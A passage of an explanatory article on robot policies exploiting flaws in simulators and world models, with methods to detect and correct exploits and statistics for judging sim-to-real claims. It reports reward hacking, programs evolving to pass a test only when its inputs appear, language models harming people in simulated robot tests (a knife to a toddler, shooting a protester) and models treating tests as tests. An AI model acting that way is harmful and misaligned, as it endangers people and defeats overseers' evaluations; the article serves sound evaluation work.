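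Several policies trained in the less accurate models partly settled into nonsensical actions that earned high reward there. Yin and colleagues report that these policies "often still transferred well" to the real robot. They suggest that a policy can learn both useful and false things from the same model, and that the false ones do little harm if the real robot never encounters the situations where they apply.

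This explanation is plausible, and it suggests how to tell harmless exploits from dangerous ones. If a policy learns a bad way to handle a second carrot that the model sometimes generates by mistake, the exploit is harmless because the real table has only one carrot. The humanoid's exploit is dangerous because it starts with an ordinary box on an ordinary table, and the policy uses it instead of grasping the box.

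PlayWorld doesn't report how many policies exploited the model and still transferred, so "often" is hard to interpret. It also reports cases where exploitation made training unstable in the model built from demonstrations and lowered real success rates. Even with better models, long training could raise the simulated score while real performance fell. These results are a reason not to discard every policy that has exploited a simulator, but each one still needs testing on the robot.

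### How to look for an exploit

Engineers can start with the easiest check, which is to plot the reward over the course of training and look for sudden rises. Feldt's brakes were suspicious because they succeeded too soon. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, some creatures bred for jumping scored nearly ten times as high as earlier ones, but watching them showed that they weren't jumping. They were tall poles with large blocks on top, and they toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole off the ground and counted as a jump. For the delivery robot, engineers would replay the highest-scoring runs and find it passing through the railing. This check misses exploits that develop gradually or look normal, such as a robot sliding along a wall, which looks much like driving along it. A sudden rise may also mean that the policy has learned a real skill.

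Once engineers suspect an artefact, they can remove or change it and see whether the score falls. They could fill the hole in the railing, or move it two metres along, and run the policy again without further training. They also need a second policy for comparison, because removing an artefact can make the task harder for any policy. In Habitat, even the policies trained without sliding lost a quarter of their score when sliding was switched off. This check only works if somebody first suspects the right artefact.

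Running the policy in a second simulator can reveal an exploit even when no one suspects a particular flaw. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained policies in a learned world model and tested them in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of tabletop tasks that stood in for the real world. Success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, a sign that the policy was adapting to the model's errors. But the second simulator may contain the same artefact. Batra and colleagues list four other simulators in which sliding was on by default, so moving a Habitat policy to one of them would not have exposed its reliance on sliding. The second simulator may also be wrong where the first is right, which would make a good policy look bad.

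Engineers can replay a suspicious simulated run on the real robot to help determine whether the simulator is wrong. They save the commands from the run, send them to the robot from the same starting point, and compare the two recordings, paying most attention to the moment just before the reward rises. With the delivery robot, they would do this very slowly, with a foam barrier in front of the steel bar. The comparison is useful only for the first few seconds, because small errors in movement soon put the two robots in different places. Recordings of normal driving can't replace the policy's own commands, because a careful human operator never drives at the railing.

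Once trained, a network can make this comparison without a real recording. The detector in *HaWMPO* takes eight generated frames, the robot's actions, its current view and its first view, and estimates how far the frames differ from what would really happen. It learned this from generated clips paired with recordings of the same actions. The developers tested it on 50 clips, 18 of which people had judged to be hallucinated. When one hallucinated clip and one other clip were picked at random, the detector gave the hallucinated one the higher estimated error 94 per cent of the time. A standard measure of image quality picked out the hallucinated clip only 31 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is not evidence of a correct prediction. The detector can still miss kinds of error that its training clips didn't contain.

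A person can also look for flaws by controlling the simulated robot. Amigo and colleagues did this with a virtual-reality headset and noted where the world model behaved oddly. This works well for finding objects that vanish or move by themselves. It is less likely to uncover something like the twitching in Sims' simulations, because few people would think of shaking a small limb several times a second to swim faster.

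Finally, engineers can test on hardware early, while the policy is still changing. This is the only check that compares the policy with the real world, but engineers can run only a few trials. If a robot succeeds in all 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An exploit that works at one railing in the city will not show up unless the robot is tested there. The best places to test are therefore those where the earlier checks disagreed.

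All of these checks become weaker if engineers also use them to choose between policies. Charles Ofria, who bred self-copying programs, tried to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent by measuring its copying rate in a separate test. The test always used the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test and then spread. When he made the inputs random, programs evolved that ran the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time, so some still passed. He eventually solved the problem by tracking the copying rate of whole family lines. Robot developers could use a simpler safeguard and reserve one test site for the final evaluation.

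### Correcting the simulator or retraining the world model

When an exploit comes from a known fault in the simulator, the most direct remedy is to repair the fault, which also helps every policy trained there afterwards. After Sims patched his engine, his creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

One repair may not be enough, though. William Punch was helping physicists find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The program then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. A copy of a whole city would have thousands of railings, and engineers would need software that searches for holes because they can't wait for a policy to find each one.

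Developers have to fix a learned world model by changing its training data, because it has no line of code to repair. The seven rounds with the humanoid are one example, and WoVR is a better-controlled one. Jiang and colleagues first trained a world model on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy. They improved the policy inside that model, recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, and used these to update the model before training the policy further. LIBERO again stood in for the real world.

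| Data for the world model | Practice starts near critical moments? | Average success on two sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 attempts by the original policy added 1.7 percentage points, while the same number by the improved policy added 6.7. Data from situations the current policy reaches therefore helped much more than additional data from the original policy. This remedy requires the real robot, and each new version of the policy may reach new situations.

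The table also supports a second remedy, giving the model's errors less time to build up. WoVR starts some practice runs from recorded frames close to a critical moment, such as a grasp that the policy tends to miss, so the model has less to predict before that moment. This added 2.8 points.

On real robots, the complete method raised average success on three tasks from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent with a Franka arm, and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent with a less precise Piper arm. Each task had 30 trials. An earlier method that lacked these safeguards reached 64.5 and 18.9 per cent, but it also used a different world model, so the difference can't be attributed to the safeguards alone.

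Its successor, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), extends short practice runs to long jobs. It divides a job such as packaging a phone into four stages, starts practice at the beginning of each stage, and gives each stage its own reward. It also smooths the policy's random exploration, because jerky movements worsened the world model's predictions. On the real robot, success at packaging the phone rose from 30 per cent before training to 75 per cent after training with the full system, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

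### Penalising predictions that look wrong

Developers can also leave the world model as it is and give the policy less reward when the predictions look unreliable. HaWMPO multiplies the reward R for each short stretch of video by a factor that depends on the detector's score:

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

H runs from 0 for a sound prediction to 1 for a badly hallucinated one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The developers mostly used an α of 0.3, so even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70 per cent of its reward. That is still more than a real failure earns, which is nothing, so the penalty discourages exploitation without ruling it out.

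On a real G1 humanoid, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at two tasks, compared with 27 for the original policy and 29 for a version of WoVR without the updates from new data. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The simulated results are mixed but more informative. The penalty raised success from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent on one set of LIBERO tasks and from 49.6 to 52.2 per cent on another. On a third, it lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent, although a stronger penalty raised it to 66.2. A team would therefore have to tune α for each kind of task, which requires trustworthy test results.

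Another way to find unreliable predictions is to run the model several times and see how much the results vary. This fails when a model is consistently wrong. Amigo and colleagues compared their large video model with a smaller one on recordings held back from training. The spread of the smaller model's predictions was only 28 per cent of its error, compared with 67 per cent for the larger model. A penalty based on this spread would have been far too weak for the smaller model.

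### Staying close to a trusted policy and stopping early

Many exploits require behaviour that no sensible policy would show. Developers can therefore penalise a new policy for moving away from one they already trust. Training then maximises

J_sim(π) − β D(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the trusted policy, D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the trusted ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the trusted policy almost never does.

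Suppose the trusted policy drives at the railing once in a thousand passes, and going through the hole earns 10 points more than going round. If this is the only choice that matters, a robot trained with β at 1 ends up driving at the railing 96 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 13 per cent with β at 2 and to 0.7 per cent with β at 5. But the same penalty would suppress a useful new manoeuvre that the trusted policy hardly ever tries.

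PlayWorld keeps the policy close to the original in a stricter way. It leaves the original policy, which turns random noise into a movement, unchanged and only trains a small additional network to choose better noise. Every movement therefore still comes from the original policy, which may be one reason some of the exploits did so little harm. The humanoid's policy was trained from scratch, without a trusted policy to keep it close to, and needed seven rounds of correction. The robots, tasks and world models all differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

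If training stops early, the policy has less time to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In the HaWMPO experiments on one set of LIBERO tasks, the policy trained without the hallucination penalty succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time after 80 training steps, 54.2 per cent after 120 and 49.6 per cent after 200, so it would have been better to stop at 120. With the penalty, success stayed at about 52 or 53 per cent throughout, so the penalty mainly prevented the late decline. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

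The simulated score can't show when to stop, because it may still be rising. Yin and colleagues recommend using trials on the real robot to decide. Testing five versions 20 times each takes 100 trials. The best-scoring version was probably a little lucky, so it needs a fresh set of trials before anyone relies on its score.

For the delivery robot, these remedies work best together. Engineers would repair the railing in the scan, keep the new policy close to one that has already driven safely, and check it on real pavements before the simulated score levels off. None of the experiments tested all three remedies together.

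### Harm on real robots so far

The recorded harm consists mainly of failed tasks and lost time. Exploitation lowered real success rates in some PlayWorld experiments. The humanoid team spent 4.4 hours recording data to correct its world model, and the Habitat team spent a week of robot time finding out how poorly its simulated scores predicted real ones. Lehman and colleagues' swimmers, soft robots and aircraft brakes existed only in simulation.

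The pendulum cart described earlier is the clearest case of damage that resembles exploitation. Its policy broke a plastic wheel with abrupt motor commands, which carried no penalty in a simulator whose wheels couldn't break. The two humanoids that broke during the ASAP experiments are a different kind of case, because they failed while the team was collecting data on demanding movements.

None of these experiments injured anyone, but a robot that learned to exploit its simulator plausibly could. If a delivery robot's simulator let it pass through the edge of a pushchair, training could teach it to take the same shortcut on a real pavement. A 40-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres a second carries 45 joules, about as much as a 4.6-kilogram weight dropped from a height of one metre.

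The lack of accidents in laboratories is weak evidence about that risk. Kadian and colleagues had a person watching and ended any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot, which stopped on contact with cardboard boxes. A policy that had learned to exploit its simulator could run in such a room for days without hurting anyone.

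## Judging whether simulated results will hold on real robots

After searching a policy for exploits, engineers still have to decide how far to trust its simulated score. That depends on what they will use the score for. To pick the best of five policies, they need a simulator that ranks them correctly. To decide whether the best policy can drive safely among pedestrians, they need a simulator that estimates the policy's failure rate fairly accurately, or enough real trials to decide without a simulator.

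### Scores, rankings and failures

*GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on testing robot policies inside learned world models, asks whether simulated scores preserve the policies' ranking, success rates and risks. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation between the simulated scores x and the real scores y,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. It equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line, even one far from the line on which the two scores are equal.

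A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures only ranking errors. For each policy, engineers find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and note the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. They then average these differences over all the policies. An MMRV of zero means that the simulator ranks every pair correctly. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates adds little to the score.

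Suppose engineers test five delivery policies on a real street and in two simulators.

| Policy | Real street | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 95% | 56% |
| B | 55% | 90% | 60% |
| C | 41% | 86% | 43% |
| D | 33% | 81% | 30% |
| E | 20% | 74% | 22% |
| Correlation with the street | | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.028 |
| Average error | | 43 points | 3.6 points |

Simulator X does better on both correlation and MMRV, and a team could rely on it if they only wanted to choose which policy to develop further. But it gives policy E a success rate of 74 per cent, when E succeeds only 20 per cent of the time on the street. Simulator Y ranks A and B in the wrong order, but its success rates are never off by more than 6 percentage points, so it is far more useful to someone deciding whether to launch.

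A correlation also depends on which policies the developers include. Suppose a simulator's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation will be about 0.95. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it will be about 0.45. Developers can therefore get a high correlation just by adding a few very bad policies. In Habitat, nearly every policy scored close to 100 per cent in simulation, and the correlation for success was only 0.18.

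Two success rates can also match while the failures behind them differ. Suppose the real delivery robot completes 80 per cent of its trips and gets stuck on a ramp in the rest, while the simulated robot completes 80 per cent and fails at a road crossing. Engineers who trusted the simulator would spend the next month improving the wrong thing. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, measure this by dividing a task into stages and computing

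Σ |f_real(s) − f_sim(s)|, summed over the stages s

where f(s) is the share of all attempts in which the decisive failure happens at stage s. The result lies between 0 and 2, and for the delivery robot it is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. They also separate planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, from errors of execution, such as dropping the right one. Their last test looks for boundaries. They find a small change in an object's position, angle or size that makes a policy's success rate drop, and check whether it drops as much in the world model.

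### World Labs' real-to-sim-to-real engine

World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds one physical task at a time in simulation, for both training and testing. World Labs published the results on 28 July 2026, a week after the robotics simulation company SceniX joined it. The company records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and makes an interactive copy from them. It then plays the same sequence of actions in the copy and on the real robot, and compares the camera images, the movement of the objects and the outcome. For training, it varies the copy's appearance, clutter, physics, camera position and starting arrangement.

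World Labs says it trained the following policies entirely in simulation and ran them on real robots.

| Task | Robot | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Route a power cord around a refrigerator | RB-Y1 | One hour without intervention |
| Slide, route, plug in and unplug a cable | YAM | One hour without intervention |
| Move test tubes with tight tolerances | Flexiv | One hour without intervention |
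| Pick single markers out of clutter | xArm | One hour without intervention |
| Pick single pencils out of a dense pile | xArm | One hour without intervention |
| Pack a box with two arms | ALOHA | Worked, including under changed lighting; no duration given |

The cable tasks are the most impressive, because cables bend and stay in contact with things, and conventional simulators handle both poorly. The claim of "zero real-world training data" applies only to training the policy. The simulator depends on recordings of the real task, including demonstrations, so a new task still takes some work on a real robot.

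World Labs also describes this as the first time that policies trained entirely in simulation have transferred directly across diverse robots and tasks. That claim is hard to accept unless it is defined more narrowly, because the UrbanVerse policy had already run on both a wheeled and a four-legged robot. The range of tasks that involve delicate contact may well be new.

For testing, World Labs used a different task, in which ALOHA passes a cube from one arm to the other. It compared several kinds of policy at successive checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. It ran each checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in the real world. In half the runs of each kind, the cube started outside the positions covered in training.

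World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and that improvements and plateaus during training appeared in both. Policies also failed at similar cube positions. In one pair of recordings, the simulated and real robots both grasp the cube near its edge and almost drop it. World Labs shows the overall comparison in charts and gives no correlation coefficient or MMRV in the text. It argues that a simulation need not match real success rates exactly as long as it supports the same decisions, which favors something like simulator X.

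The agreement on where failures happen is the most valuable part of these results, because engineers can use it to decide what to train next. But it comes from a single task, handing over a rigid cube. World Labs concludes that "any robotics team" can now use the engine to screen its policies, which is a much broader claim than this test supports. The company didn't publish the same comparison for cables, where a simulator is more likely to be wrong.

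### What fifty trials or one hour can establish

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds in 40 of its 50 real trials from familiar positions. With p as the observed success rate, n as the number of trials and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which here runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. The same success rate in 1,000 simulated trials gives an interval of 77 to 82 per cent. The simulated rate is therefore known much more precisely, but the extra trials don't reduce the simulator's own error.

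Fifty trials are also too few to rank similar checkpoints. If one checkpoint succeeds in 40 of 50 trials and another in 35, the difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −7 to 27 points. Engineers would need roughly 290 real trials of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70 and 80 per cent. When a company reports that simulation preserves the ranking of its checkpoints, the real-world ranking of similar checkpoints may be partly due to luck.

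Engineers can get more out of their real trials by pairing each with a simulated one from the same starting position. They estimate the real success rate as

(success rate in many simulated trials) + (average of real minus simulated result over the pairs)

Suppose that in 50 paired trials the simulated robot succeeds four times when the real one fails, and fails once when the real one succeeds, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 6 percentage points. If the policy succeeds 84 per cent of the time in 1,000 further simulated trials, the corrected estimate is 78 per cent, give or take 9 points. The 50 real trials alone would give 80 per cent, give or take 11. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without a simulator would take about 78 real trials, so simulation reduces the number needed by about 28. The reduction would be smaller, or zero, with a simulator that agreed with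 reality less often.

The one-hour runs need a different calculation. If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). At three failures an hour, a robot has a 5 per cent chance of getting through one hour without any, so an hour without failure excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about three an hour. A robot that needed help every half hour on average would have about a 14 per cent chance of producing such a recording.

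The five runs were on different tasks, so a buyer can learn little about how well a robot handles cables from a successful hour with test tubes. World Labs also doesn't say how many one-hour runs it attempted or how many times each robot completed its task. In an hour, a robot could plug in a cable 180 times at 20 seconds each, or 12 times at five minutes each.

Longer runs narrow the range slowly. To show that the delivery robot fails less than once in an eight-hour shift, its makers need 24 hours without a failure. To show that it fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 hours, they need 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots would collect those hours in four working days, but they would be operating among real pedestrians.

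### Testing policies inside a video model

World Labs builds a separate simulation for each task. A video model could in principle save that work by generating whatever scene engineers want to test. Google DeepMind tried this with its Gemini Robotics policies, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes.

Researchers further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on recordings of robots. The resulting model predicts what four cameras will see, given the current view and the positions the robot is about to move to. A policy runs inside the model by choosing movements based on the generated images. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged every generated attempt, and the researchers compared the results with real trials.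 The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

The simulated scores ranked the eight versions accurately and had a strong linear relationship with the real scores, but they were consistently too low. The model was therefore useful for comparing versions, though not for predicting how often a version would succeed.

The team then edited the opening images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and reproduced the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation across these conditions was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, although the correlation is imprecise with so few conditions. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached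 for a familiar banana. Every version did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the versions hard to compare.

Each attempt lasted only eight seconds, and small objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. This makes the model less suitable than World Labs' engine for a task such as routing a cable, which takes longer and depends on contact. But the DeepMind team compared its model with reality on five tasks, while World Labs reports a comparison on one.

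Other video models make the opposite error and score policies too high. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline models tended to turn failed grasps into successes. On the line fitted to their scores, a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time gets about 18 per cent, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gets about 91, so the worst policies are overrated most. Further training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though this was measured against a conventional simulator, not a real robot. Since some models score policies too low and others too high, engineers have to measure the bias of each model they use.

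The design of a test matters as much as the correlation it produces. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between generated and real success rates for six policies, but its model received the actions that each policy had chosen in the real trial. Those actions contain information about what really happened, because a robot that misses a cup usually reaches for it again. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a harder test, in which eight policies chose their actions based on generated images. The resulting ranking closely matched a real-world leaderboard, and the correlation rose with the number of trials. The comparison took 100 hours on one type of graphics processor.

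Simulated results can even rank policies in the wrong order. Under one setting in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on real robots.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives more reason for caution. They ran the same policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, and compared how the policies failed. On 20 two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often planning and execution errors occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best tracked success rates, were poor at showing which policies failed at which stage.

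The boundary results are more worrying for safety. In 95.2 per cent of comparisons on those tasks, a small change in the scene affected success less in the world model than in the reference environment. In the paper's example, moving a basket makes a policy fail in the reference environment, but the world model still shows it succeeding. Engineers who relied on such a model would think the policy worked under a wider range of conditions than it does.

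Most of this evidence is simulated. Of the 6,900 reference runs used to study types and stages of failure, 400 took place on a real robot, a G1 humanoid that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The boundary tests had no real runs. They still show that a world model can match its reference on successes but differ on failures, so a good correlation alone does not rule out this mismatch in other models.

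### Sixty-one successes out of a hundred

When a simulated score has not been checked against real trials, it is less certain how a real robot would perform. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). A model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and task details.

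The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

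These results are good evidence that the models can work out what to do and make the right movements under the simulator's rules. Because the rooms were changed, the models are also unlikely to have memorised one scene. But even in the simulator, ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

It is unknown whether a real G1 would do as well. The coffee task requires pouring at least 150 millilitres of water through a filter and spilling no more than 5 per cent, so success depends on how the simulated water behaves, and DeepMind's Veo study lists liquids among the things that physics simulators handle badly. The failures are also hard to interpret. The models may have failed at the laundry because they are poor at handling cloth, or because the simulated cloth is harder to grip than real cloth.

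A score like this also measures the model and its controls together. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore perform very differently on a real humanoid with a different walking controller.

Artificial Analysis had published a separate test with physical robot arms a month earlier, but results from arms on a bench can't confirm a walking humanoid's score. The easiest useful check would be to repeat the piano and dishwasher tasks about 20 times each on a real G1. If the real robot did well at the same task as the simulated one and badly at the other, the simulated scores would deserve more trust.

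Such figures date quickly because progress is fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. In three months, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent. Language models now hold the top two places on its index, ahead of systems built specifically for robots. But Playground finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

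### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators of self-driving vehicles have had to decide what simulated evidence is worth, because no manufacturer can drive enough real kilometres to meet every danger. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation if they can show that it is credible. The regulation bases credibility on five properties:

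- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the vehicle's operating conditions and the assessment at hand

Fitness for purpose is the most useful of these because it ties the judgement to a particular claim. Measured stopping distances could make a simulator credible for braking on wet roads, but they would not show whether its pedestrians step into the road as often as real ones do.

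The United Nations now has similar rules. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion Global Technical Regulation serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It requires virtual, track and real-world testing, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) sets out, and continued monitoring once vehicles are on the road. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports.

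Both sets of rules require a driving system to do at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. To show this, a manufacturer submits a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Because approval depends on this argument rather than on one number, no particular correlation between simulated and real results is enough. A manufacturer that wanted to use generated scenes like the Waymo World Model's tornado would have to argue that they are credible evidence for the specific claim they are meant to support.

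This approach suits simulators, whose accuracy varies by use, but it leaves a lot to the assessors' judgement. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs explains how to assess a simulator's credibility but adds no new obligations. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

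According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled road vehicles. It does not cover humanoids or drones, and it almost certainly does not cover knee-high robots that travel on the pavement.

Drones have the closest equivalent. European operators of riskier flights use the specific operations risk assessment. At its middle level of assurance, they can use flight tests or simulation to show that their emergency procedures work, provided they prove the simulation valid for that purpose. Humanoids appear to have nothing as specific. General machine-safety law covers them in the EU, and ISO 25785-1, an international standard for robots that must actively balance, was still in draft in 2025. Until such rules exist, a buyer could reasonably ask a humanoid's maker for the kind of credibility argument that a carmaker has to provide.

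### Dangers that nobody can stage

Simulated dangers, such as Waymo's tornado, are hard to check against reality, but the DeepMind team found a partial solution. It generated hazardous tabletop scenes and used the Veo model to simulate a policy acting in them. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When asked to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

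This confirms that the model can find real faults. It doesn't show how many the model misses, because the team reports only examples of unsafe behaviour, not a comparison that includes scenes the model predicted to be safe. Engineers could estimate the number of missed faults by also rebuilding a random sample of those scenes.

Language models that control robots raise the same problem with more complicated behaviour. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written tests. When controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Models like it often failed because they didn't understand what was around them. The researchers designed the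 scenes to expose failures, so the figures don't estimate how often this would happen in a home. But they show that written tests can be a poor substitute for tests in which the model controls a robot, even a simulated one.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) simulates a delivery robot that has a gun among its tools. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. Three other models never shot anyone. If each of them also had 30 runs per scene, their true rate of shooting in that scene could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Researchers cannot repeat the experiment with a real gun and a real protester, so they can only check parts of it, such as whether a model recognises a person equally well in real and simulated camera images.

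An AI system might also behave differently because it can tell that the scene is simulated. Simple robot policies, such as Wei and colleagues' block-pushers, already treat simulated and real scenes differently. A visible difference between the images is enough for this, even if the policy has no understanding of tests.

Language models might behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assessors judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43 per cent of one set of test transcripts. Cheema complains that the company gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Those tests did not involve robots, and no published experiment seems to show that a model controls a robot more carefully because it has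 noticed the simulator.

The effect could also go the other way. A model that thinks a crude simulated warehouse is a video game might shoot a protester there but not in a real warehouse. Researchers could test for both effects by varying the realism of the graphics while keeping the danger the same, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Reading a claim of successful transfer

Published studies of transfer compare methods better than they show how certain their results are. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on robot learning, 43 of them on transfer from simulation to reality. In 78.4 per cent of the papers, the comparison isolated the component that was supposed to help, such as a simulator or a pretrained network. Only 8.1 per cent also reported how much the results varied between trials or training runs. They found no case of an independent group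 repeating the exact comparison. One person did most of the grading, and the papers aren't a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

A reader can test a claim of successful transfer with these questions:

1. Did a physical robot run the policy, and was it the same version that earned the simulated score?
2. How many attempts did the robot make, and how many succeeded? A video of one success leaves out the number of failures.
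3. What counted as success, who judged it, and how often did a person help?
4. Had the policy trained in a copy of the place where it took the test? The best policy in the Flexion comparison had, which makes its simulated score a poor guide to other buildings.
5. What real data did the developers use, including recordings for building the simulator and photographs for training an image network?
6. Did the competing method get the same robot time, the same data and equally careful tuning?
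7. Did the developers choose the checkpoint, the simulator settings or the best hour of video after seeing the real results? If so, they need a fresh test.
8. How wide is the uncertainty, and does it cover repeated training runs as well as repeated attempts?
9. If the claim is that simulation predicts reality, over how many policies and tasks, and do the failures match as well as the scores?
10. Does the test resemble the job? A robot that crosses a dry car park 50 times hasn't shown that it can deliver groceries in November.
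11. Has a group with no stake in the result repeated it?
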